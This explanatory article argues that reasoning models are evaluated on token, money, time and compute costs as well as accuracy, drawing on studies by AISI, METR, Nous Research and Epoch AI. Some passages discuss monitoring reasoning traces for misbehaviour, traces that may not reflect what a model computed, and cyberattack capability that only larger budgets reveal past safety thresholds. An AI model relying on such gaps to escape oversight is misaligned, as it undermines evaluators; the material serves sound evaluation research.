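# Evaluating reasoning models on the cost of reaching an answer as well as on correctness

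## Reasoning models, their tokens and their test scores

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it gives a final answer. Researchers usually compare these models by accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. But two models with the same accuracy can differ several-fold in how much they write, and so in how much users pay and how long they wait. Since late 2024, some researchers and testing firms have therefore measured the cost of reaching an answer as well as accuracy.

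"Reasoning" is a label for this kind of output. Raschka warns in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* against taking it literally, just as nobody takes an artificial neural network for a working brain. Raschka adds that most large language models were in effect reasoning models by mid-2026.

### Tokens and reasoning traces

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. In *Understanding and counting tokens*, OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The average varies by language, and two models can divide the same passage into different tokens.

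The working that a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace. Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, lists the usual contents: planning, calculations, checks, failed attempts, self-corrections. Here is an invented specimen, for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 divide evenly by 3 or by 5:

> I need the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that divide by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 33 + 20 = 53. Wait, 15 and 30 are in both groups, so I counted them twice. The multiples of 15 up to 100 are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, which makes 6. So 53 − 6 = 47. Let me check that another way. Each run of 15 numbers has 7 that qualify, so the six runs up to 90 give 42. After 90, the numbers 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 also qualify, which adds 5 and makes 47. The answer is 47.

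This trace is about 115 words, or some 150 tokens, for a two-digit answer. The first result, 53, is wrong, and the passage that begins with "Wait" corrects it. Everything after "Let me check" solves the problem again by another method and does not change the answer. Real traces contain the same kinds of steps but are usually much longer. OpenAI's current developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

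Users often cannot read the trace. When OpenAI launched o1, the model that made the approach popular, it chose to show only a summary. Its reasons, given in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unaltered trace that it could monitor for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic also shows users a summary of Claude's thinking, according to its *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. OpenAI's API customers pay the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible output, so a one-line reply can be expensive. Marie cautions that even a trace users can read in full is not guaranteed to show what the model computed.

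### Why more working can raise accuracy

A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Once the model has written "33 multiples of 3", it can use that result in later steps. Without a trace, it would have to compute 47 from the question while producing the first token or two of its reply. With a trace, the model can also notice a mistake, as it does in the specimen with the numbers counted twice.

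Models pick up these habits in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described an influential training method when it released its model R1 in January 2025. The model writes a trace and an answer to a problem whose solution a program can check, for instance with a symbolic mathematics tool or by running tests on code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek did not grade the steps of the trace, but Raschka recounts that rewarding the outcome was enough for the model to start explaining its steps, backtracking and correcting itself. This kind of reward also does not penalize length, so a model that checks every result three times still gets the full reward if its final answer is correct.

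OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Because o1 had extra training and also worked for longer, this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. When OpenAI let the same model think for longer, its accuracy on the exam kept rising, which is better evidence that longer working helps. OpenAI plotted this rise against computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor.

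### Effort settings and budgets

Developers now let customers decide roughly how much a model writes. An effort setting adjusts how much the model reasons, while a budget limits the tokens, money or time it may use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has five effort levels, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and explains that at a low level the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than at higher levels. A separate parameter caps the total output, including both thinking and the reply.

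OpenAI offers a similar scale and a similar cap for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the tokens run out while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays for the trace but receives no answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Google also used to let customers cap thinking tokens and now offers levels for its newer Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's documentation. *E1*, a paper on training models to follow effort settings, argues against asking users for an exact number of tokens because they would have to know beforehand how hard the problem is.

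To make an effort setting work, developers can put the charge for length back into training. The prompt states the desired effort, and the reward falls with every token written. Raschka infers such a scheme for Inkling, a model from the company Thinking Machines, which has not published its exact formula. In its simplest form it would be

reward = *m* − *λ* × *T*

where *m* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the number of tokens, and *λ* is a charge per token that is high when the prompt asks for low effort. With an invented charge of 0.00002, a correct answer earns 0.96 if it took 2,000 tokens and 0.80 if it took 10,000. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was harsher. On simple checkable tasks it set the reward to −1 whenever a response ran over its budget.

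Effort settings change the amount of text a model writes much more than they change its score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many developers, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and so is not a plain accuracy figure. At low effort the model wrote 13.1 million tokens and scored 58. At maximum effort it wrote 143.7 million, eleven times as many, and scored 66. The last step up, from "xhigh" to "max", added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also gained less at the higher settings. Artificial Analysis lists its scores as 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57, from the lowest setting to the highest. A model's name therefore doesn't fully describe what was tested unless the effort setting is given too.

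### How a benchmark produces one figure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. In mathematics the rule is usually simple. The tester runs the model on each question, takes the final answer, compares it with the known solution and records a 1 or a 0. Accuracy is the average of these marks:

accuracy = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of questions. The trace plays no part in the sum. A model that went straight to 47 and a model that reached 47 after six rounds of checking both get a 1.

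EvalScope's *Evaluating the Thinking Efficiency of Models*, a guide to a piece of testing software, describes the developers' test of a small reasoning model on the 500 problems of MATH-500, which come in five levels of difficulty. The model got about 95% of the 43 easiest problems right, 97% of the 90 at level two, 96% of the 105 at level three, 91% of the 128 at level four and 86% of the 134 hardest. That works out to 92% across all 500 problems, which is the figure that would normally appear in a comparison with other models.

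Testers often let a model try each question several times and average the results, which is how o1 could score 11.1 out of 15, or 74%, on the AIME. They may also combine the attempts. o1's accuracy rose to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. These three scores took very different amounts of computation.

### How the question of cost arose

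OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. By the end of that year, researchers had noticed that models of this type could do far more work than a question needed. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed one that worked out 2 plus 3 thirteen times in a single response.

In August 2025, the AI company Nous Research made an early call for a standard test of the problem in its post *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, subtitled "The Missing Benchmark". The company tested a range of models on trivial knowledge questions, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. Because many developers hid the raw reasoning traces, it used the number of tokens billed to estimate how much the models reasoned.

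The five knowledge questions, such as one asking for the capital of Australia, needed no reasoning. Every model answered all five correctly, so accuracy could not separate them, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average for a one-word reply. When a version of DeepSeek-R1 was asked which continent Brazil is on, its trace gave the answer at once, then continued with "Let me double-check that fact to be sure", speculation about whether the question was for a school assignment, and discussion of whether to mention the southern hemisphere. The trace of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b just restated the question and gave the answer.

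The contrast was as sharp on a problem that required some work, an AIME question about apples on six trees. The DeepSeek model used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and gpt-oss-120b used 268. In the sample traces that Nous Research printed, both models answered 220. The company attributed part of the difference to terser language and part to fewer rounds of checking after reaching the answer. Across the whole set, open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which could cancel out their lower price per token.

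The study was small, with five knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a handful of puzzles, each run five times per model. Nous Research also chose questions that models could finish within 30,000 tokens, which excluded the hardest problems, where long reasoning helps most. The models it tested have long been superseded and its ratios are out of date, but models with equal scores still differ in how many tokens they use. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* that the two models had tied for first place on a newer version of its index, with GPT-6 Astra writing 27,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 writing 78,000.

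### Three invented models

Suppose a tester gives the same 100 problems to models A, B and C, and each model costs $10 per million tokens. Each model's token count is the same from problem to problem, and the charge for reading the question is small enough to ignore. The cost in dollars is then proportional to the number of tokens written, although in practice prices, waiting times and computation often don't rise and fall with token counts.

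| Model | Correct out of 100 | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2,000 | $0.02 | $2 |
| B | 80 | 10,000 | $0.10 | $10 |
| C | 90 | 12,000 | $0.12 | $12 |

C has the highest accuracy, and A and B tie for second, but a customer who paid for all three runs might question that ranking. C solved ten more problems than A for an extra $10, which is good value for finding faults in a bridge design but poor value for answering quiz questions. B cost five times as much as A and was no more accurate. Its extra 8,000 tokens per problem may have been padding or checks that would make its answers safer to rely on, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

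## Why one accuracy figure may not be enough

The puzzle about model B, whose extra 8,000 tokens may have been padding or useful checks, is one case of a general argument against judging models by accuracy alone. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's accuracy depends on how much it may spend.
2. Models with equal accuracy spend different amounts.
3. A difference in spending can come from a difference in how the models work. One may glance over its answer where another solves the whole problem again.
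4. These differences matter to the people who use the models and to those who oversee them.

If all four claims are true, a table of accuracy figures leaves out something its readers would want, but the evidence for the claims is uneven. Researchers can test the first two directly, by changing a model's budget and by counting its tokens. Token counts alone can't establish the third, because they don't show what the tokens were used for. The fourth is partly a judgement about what people need, and it will hold for some uses more than others.

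In July 2024, two months before the preview of the reasoning model o1, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *AI Agents That Matter* that anyone can raise a model's accuracy by calling it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. Where a program can check the answers, retrying until one passes works even better. Their example was DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, which solved almost no problems on a single try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A ranking that ignores cost may therefore just show who paid for the most retries. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, cites this passage in a July 2026 note on ways to score agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a command line.

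### Score curves

METR's note describes a model by its score curve, *s*(*x*), which gives the score the model reaches when it may spend *x* in money, tokens or time. The score can be the quality of one piece of work, the chance of solving one problem or the share of a benchmark solved. A whole curve is awkward to put in a table, so testers usually reduce it to one number, and there are three common ways to do so.

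- **Score at fixed spending.** The tester picks an amount *x̄* and reports *s*(*x̄*). METR calls this the typical way to report a test.
- **Score at the plateau.** The tester raises the budget until the curve is nearly flat and reports the height it has reached. A curve that never flattens has no such score.
- **Spending at a fixed score.** The tester picks a target *s̄* and reports the smallest spending that reaches it, written *s*⁻¹(*s̄*). A model that never reaches the target has no finite figure.

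Two models can rank differently under these readings. Suppose a tester runs two invented models, D and E, on 100 problems under five different token limits.

| Token limit per problem | D, correct out of 100 | E, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 64 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 69 | 69 |
| 80,000 | 70 | 84 |
| 320,000 | 70 | 85 |

D solves 20 more problems than E at 5,000 tokens, but E solves 14 more at 80,000 and leads 85 to 70 at the plateau. A tester who happened to choose 20,000 tokens would report a tie, and readers would think the models were interchangeable. The better choice also depends on how many correct answers are needed. D reaches 64 with 5,000 tokens, fewer than E needs, but only E can reach 80. A company with a million easy queries a day and a mathematician with one hard problem should choose different models, and no single score in the table is enough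 to guide both choices.

Performance curves also cross in practice. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks how agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improve as they use more tokens, on an Elo scale like the one for chess players. The agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent fresh attempts using the same number of tokens, while past human contestants kept improving. METR expects the same pattern on most tasks today, with agents outperforming people when little money is available and people outperforming agents when there is a lot.

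### What a larger budget does to the score

The most extensive tests of the first premise come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes one set. AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents cybersecurity tasks with much higher limits than testers usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so software condensed the earlier history as the agent worked. Token budgets like these cover what a model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its history at every step, so a budget of ten million tokens allows for far less reasoning than the number suggests.

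Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. The longer runs were affordable, at around $10 on average and always under $60, but a full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several repeats of each. AISI warned that it had tested only cybersecurity, and that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

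The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This looks like steady progress on a chart with a logarithmic budget axis, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the cost of each further point grows exponentially. In a hypothetical case where each doubling adds 4 points, gaining 20 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the original budget.

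AISI also expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. AISI calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

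This measure depends strongly on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that one recent model had a horizon of around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models at the time, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. When AISI described the task suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

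The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to be improving. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the trend is exponential, that difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A government that tracked only the small-budget figures would overestimate how much time it has to prepare.

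AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for week-long work, but this is only a loose guide because it rises faster than the fitted exponent allows. Although individual tasks varied widely around the trend, it does explain why a fixed token cap penalizes the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

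*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same effects appear outside cybersecurity, using five other benchmarks. Most of the team works at AISI, and the July figures draw partly on this study, so it extends AISI's evidence to new subjects but is not an independent check on it. The team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model tried every task ten times, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it was told only that its answer had been saved.

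The researchers then built a curve from these long runs. For each run, they recorded the token count at which the model first reached its best score. The run counts as zero for budgets below that count and as its best score from there on, and the curve is the average over all runs at each budget. If three of four runs solve a task, at 0.4 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens, the curve is at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 50 million.

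| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
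| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are rough estimates. Models differed so much that the error margins are nearly as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small, yet AISI's July post, using the same curves, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. These results can both be true because testers already give agents many millions of tokens on these benchmarks, and most of the rise happens before that point.

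The scoring method was also generous. A run got credit for a correct answer at any point, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so these curves cannot fall. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. Feedback also inflated some gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget raised scores by 15.5 points for models that were told whether they were right and by 8.3 points for those that weren't. The second figure is closer to what someone could expect when asking a question they don't know the answer to. The first premise still holds for this benchmark and for FrontierMath.

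Single scores used to be less misleading. Until late 2025, according to AISI, most agents stopped improving early, and a bigger budget mostly just increased the cost. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests this was because early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 benefited from extra computation only up to the largest amount they had used on a task in training. A model that had never written more than 100,000 tokens on a training task would do no better with a million. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Outsiders don't know how much computation developers use per task in training, so they can't easily predict when a new model will stop improving.

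### From unequal spending to different ways of working

The ties already described, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are almost enough to support the second premise. But as the table for D and E shows, two models may tie only because the tester's budget happened to fall where their curves cross, and at any other budget one would have been ahead.

Different token counts do not by themselves show that two models work differently. Two models can do the same work and produce different counts because they divide text into tokens differently or because one writes terse notes where the other writes full sentences. On the problem about apples, Nous Research had to look at the traces to tell terse wording from fewer checks.

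McFadyen and colleagues recorded every submission and found that, without feedback, 94% of attempts on FrontierMath ended because the model kept giving the same answer and 6% because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens. Models got most of the benefit of resubmitting within three answers on FrontierMath but needed about twelve on Humanity's Last Exam, where they made many short attempts. So a large token count could reflect many quick guesses on one benchmark and one long stretch of work with tools on another.

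Success rates also depended on how the token budget was divided. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten as a success if any of them was right, though ten attempts are of little use to someone who can't recognize the right answer among them. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. With small budgets, one long attempt was better on both benchmarks. Splitting became better at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 9 million or more on FrontierMath.

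These results show that the same number of tokens can be used for quite different work. But they mostly compare benchmarks and test set-ups, and the third premise is about pairs of models with the same accuracy. To establish it for such a pair, a researcher has to label what each passage in the traces does, for example whether it makes progress or rechecks a result. This is hard when the traces are hidden, and even a visible trace may not show what the model computed. For now, the third premise is well supported as a possibility and in single cases. Token counts can give researchers a reason to look for a difference in method, but they don't prove that one exists.

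### Who needs to know

Users notice the differences in how much they pay and how long they wait. Overseers, such as regulators and developers' safety teams, worry about dangerous abilities that appear only when a model uses many tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of cyberattack tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the tester used the smaller budget, a safety rule that takes effect at 20% would not apply to this model, even though a well-funded attacker could use the larger budget.

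Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, argued in a 2026 conference talk to machine-learning researchers, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. Brown argued that they hide more as developers find new ways to use computation on a task, such as longer reasoning and teams of cooperating agents. Brown proposed that testers publish curves of performance against computation, and that developers rewrite their preparedness frameworks, the internal rules for handling dangerous abilities, to allow for realistic heavy use.

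This argument is strong for dangerous abilities, where the relevant measure is the highest point anyone could afford. It is a weaker reason to care about every difference in token count. A model that writes 3,000 tokens where 300 would do is wasteful, but that waste is not evidence of what it could do with 50 million. The fourth premise depends on price and waiting time for ordinary users, and on the length of the trace for someone who must read it.

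### When one score is enough

A curve of score against spending adds little when it is flat. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. METR accepts that a single score is fine in such cases, given a reasonable amount of spending. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where an agent can test its own work, by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little where it gets no such signal. This may explain the HealthBench result, since a medical conversation gives the model no code to run.

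But a tester has to measure at least a few points on a curve to know that it is flat, and it may be flat only under one set of rules. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions did help on HealthBench. When they counted an answer as a success if it beat the median score, the success rate rose by 14 points from the first submission to the best, mostly within three submissions. The models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, so a user who took the last answer would have been worse off. A flat curve also doesn't refute the second premise, because one model can level off after 1,000 tokens and another at the same score after 10,000, as on the knowledge questions where every model in Nous Research's test scored full marks.

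### Being right comes first

Someone who asks about a drug dose wants the correct figure and will hardly care whether it cost two cents or ten. METR makes the related point that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. A tester who subtracted a fixed penalty from a model's score for every token could end up recommending a cheaper, less accurate model to a hospital that would gladly have paid for a more accurate one.

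This is a good objection to letting cost outweigh correctness, but a single accuracy figure still isn't enough, because a user who cares only about being right needs the score at their own budget. If the tester's budget was 5,000 tokens, the published figure would lead this user to choose D, even though E would be right far more often at 80,000.

An average can also hide how dependable a model's correct answers are. A model that solves the same 50 problems out of 100 every time and a model that has an even chance on each of the 100 both average 50%. McFadyen and colleagues call the share of tasks a model can solve its reach, and the consistency with which it solves them its reliability. They counted a task as within reach only if at least two independent attempts had solved it. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the study and were more reliable on five. They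 also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve on four. Progress between generations therefore came mostly from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and only on some benchmarks from using fewer tokens.

### Falling prices

One objection to measuring costs is that they will soon be trivial. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they take less than eight months to fall fivefold, which would offset model B's cost disadvantage against model A.

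Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives an average decline of about 47% a quarter since 2023 over five benchmarks. These figures track the cheapest way to reach an old score, which is METR's third reading of the curve, spending at a fixed score, so they are good news for users who need only last year's performance.

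*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But many customers want the leading models, and the cost of running those on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When the study adjusted the trend in scores for cost, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast as it was without the adjustment. The adjustment made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

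Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half in a year. Epoch AI reported a much faster decline, probably in part because it follows only the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. The buyer's price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

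A price cut that applies to every model also leaves the ratio between two models' costs unchanged. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, B still costs five times as much as A, and a person who has to read B's traces still has five times as much to read. So the objection holds for customers who can wait and whose tasks stay the same, but not for customers at the frontier. Lower prices also don't reduce the time people spend reading traces.

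### Bigger tasks or bought accuracy

Token counts may be rising because people now give models larger tasks, which would take a person more work too. Ryan Greenblatt makes this objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, and proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If a model costs ten times as much on a task that would take a person ten times as long, the fraction stays the same, because the extra tokens went into a larger task rather than into raising accuracy. If it costs ten times as much on the same task, the fraction rises tenfold. Only this second kind of growth brings AI closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

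Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 was of the first kind, though the charts in the post use made-up data to illustrate the idea. AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 fits this view, since the tokens needed then grow no faster than the human time. AISI's time horizons look more mixed, because they grew only six- or sevenfold when the token budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. If the agents had used their full budget each time, they would have used about three times as many tokens per hour of human work. Many runs finish early, so the real increase is probably smaller, but some of the gain does seem to have come from using more tokens per hour of human work.

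The distinction limits what we can conclude from a rise in average token use over the years when the tasks have also changed. It matters much less when comparing two models on the same benchmark. Each task requires the same human effort in both cases, so a fivefold difference in tokens can't come from the size of the task.

### The price of measuring a curve

Testing leading models is also difficult in practice because some evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), which introduces a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running series of time horizons. Results under this cap understate what the best models can do, but they stay comparable over the years. Without the cap, the models would succeed at so many tasks that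 AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

A tester who has run a model to 50 million tokens can read off its score at 2.5 million without running it again. METR cautions that this isn't quite the same as a real test at the lower budget. A person who has a week for a job plans it differently from one who has a day, and a model that knew its limit might also work differently. If so, scores taken partway through long runs understate how well models can do on small budgets. METR says nobody yet knows how large this effect is, and recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored.

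## Counting cost in tokens, money, time and computation

A tester who plots scores against resources used must choose a unit for those resources, and the choice can affect which of two models looks more efficient. Suppose a large model, F, that writes little and a small model, G, that writes a lot both answer the same question correctly. The tester also runs G five times in parallel and takes the majority answer.

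| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Wait | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, one attempt | 2,000 | $20 | $0.04 | 40 seconds | 800 trillion |
| G, one attempt | 10,000 | $2 | $0.02 | 50 seconds | 400 trillion |
| G, five attempts at once | 50,000 | $2 | $0.10 | 50 seconds | 2,000 trillion |

In these invented figures, F writes 50 tokens a second and G writes 200. F uses fewer tokens and answers sooner, while G costs less money and uses less computation. Running G five times in parallel multiplies its tokens, money and computation by five but doesn't change the waiting time.

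### Generated tokens

Tokens are the easiest unit to collect because providers report a token count with every bill. The count also stays the same when a company changes its prices. It works well for comparing two effort settings of one model.

Counting tokens works less well for comparing different models, partly because each developer uses its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and it may turn the same text into about 35% more tokens, according to the blog post *llm deprecations and price changes*. A rise from 10,000 to 13,500 tokens could therefore come entirely from the new tokenizer, with the model doing the same work. When OpenRouter (2026), a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models, compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, it avoided this problem by counting the tokens itself, in the same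 way for both.

Testers can recount the tokens in text they can see, but for a hidden trace they have only the number on the developer's bill. They can't use the length of a published summary instead. Tokens from different models also take different amounts of computation. In the table, each token from F takes ten times as many operations as one from G.

### Dollars

The bill for one query is

cost = *p*ᵢₙ × *n*ᵢₙ + *p*ₒᵤₜ × *n*ₒᵤₜ

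where *n*ᵢₙ and *n*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, and *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per token. Reasoning tokens count as output, which usually costs several times as much as input.

Most of the money spent on running a reasoning model goes on reasoning tokens. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) calculated these tokens' share of the bill by multiplying their number by the output price and dividing by the total cost. The median share was 94.7% over their runs of reasoning models on seven benchmarks. The share also rose with reasoning effort. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it went from 76.7% at "high" to 85.5% at "xhigh".

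These benchmarks gave a model each question once and took one reply, so the input was short. Agents have a different mix of costs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs by Kimi K3 at maximum effort. Output of all kinds made up 2.5% of the tokens and 50% of the cost. Cached input, which is earlier text that the provider had kept in memory and charged for at a discount, made up 94.4% of the tokens and 37.6% of the cost.

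Customers want to know the cost in dollars, but a price reflects business decisions as well as the resources used. Wani and colleagues found that running the same open-weight models was 2 to 26 times cheaper on their own server than through a cloud service. One GPQA Diamond run with a large Qwen model cost $4.89 in the cloud and $0.19 on the server, although the computation was the same. The server figures assume that the owner keeps a million-dollar machine busy for five years, and the three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells such machines.

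Incomplete cache records can also distort a cost comparison. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a data-analysis task at $8.46 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 for a GLM model. The GPT-6 Astra figure includes the cache discount, but the GLM figure is an upper bound because its usage records didn't show which tokens came from a cache. The missing data hardly matters here because the gap is so large, but it could reverse a close result.

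Charging every model the same rate is one way to keep price differences out of the comparison. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) prices every model's runs at $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million generated tokens. The resulting cost is a token count that weights generated tokens eight times as heavily as input tokens, so differences between tokenizers still affect the comparison.

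### Waiting time

A model writes its tokens one after another, so a longer trace takes more time. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* reports time in two ways. Time per task is the number of output tokens divided by the output speed, and GPT-6 Luna at low effort has the shortest, at 0.6 minutes. Time to first answer token is the wait until the reply begins, including any thinking, and it matters more to someone using a chat window.

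A model's speed depends on the provider's hardware and on how busy the provider is, so the same model can run at different speeds on different providers. Artificial Analysis uses either the speed of the developer's own service or the median across providers. Its formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a program to finish.

Time and token use differ most when a system makes several attempts at once and chooses the most common answer. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had a separate setting for the number of attempts, according to *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a 2025 post by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The user waits only for the slowest attempt but pays for all of them, so a tester who measured only time would miss most of the cost of the extra accuracy.

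### Arithmetic operations

Counting the arithmetic avoids both price lists and tokenizers. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, makes the case for this unit. A price per million tokens tells a customer neither how many tokens the model will need nor whether the answer will be right. The company therefore counts operations per correct answer:

operations per correct answer ≈ 2 × *N* × *n* / accuracy

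Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *n* is the average number of tokens in a response. The factor of 2 appears because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.

DatologyAI tested small models that answer questions about images. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion parameters, wrote 1,284 tokens per response on average and got 70.4% of answers right. This gives 2 × 4 billion × 1,284 / 0.704, or about 14.6 trillion operations per correct answer. DatologyAI's own model of the same size, trained on concise examples, used 0.41 trillion and got 69.1% right. The models are the same size and almost equally accurate, so nearly all of the 35-fold gap comes from the length of their responses. DatologyAI sells the data selection that produced its model, and Qwen3.5-4B wrote the longest responses of the rival models that size, so a 35-fold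 gap is not typical.

More broadly, the company argues that engineers usually try to save computation by shrinking the model and treat the length of its output as fixed. The savings from a smaller model and a shorter output multiply, so a model half the size that writes half as much needs a quarter of the operations.

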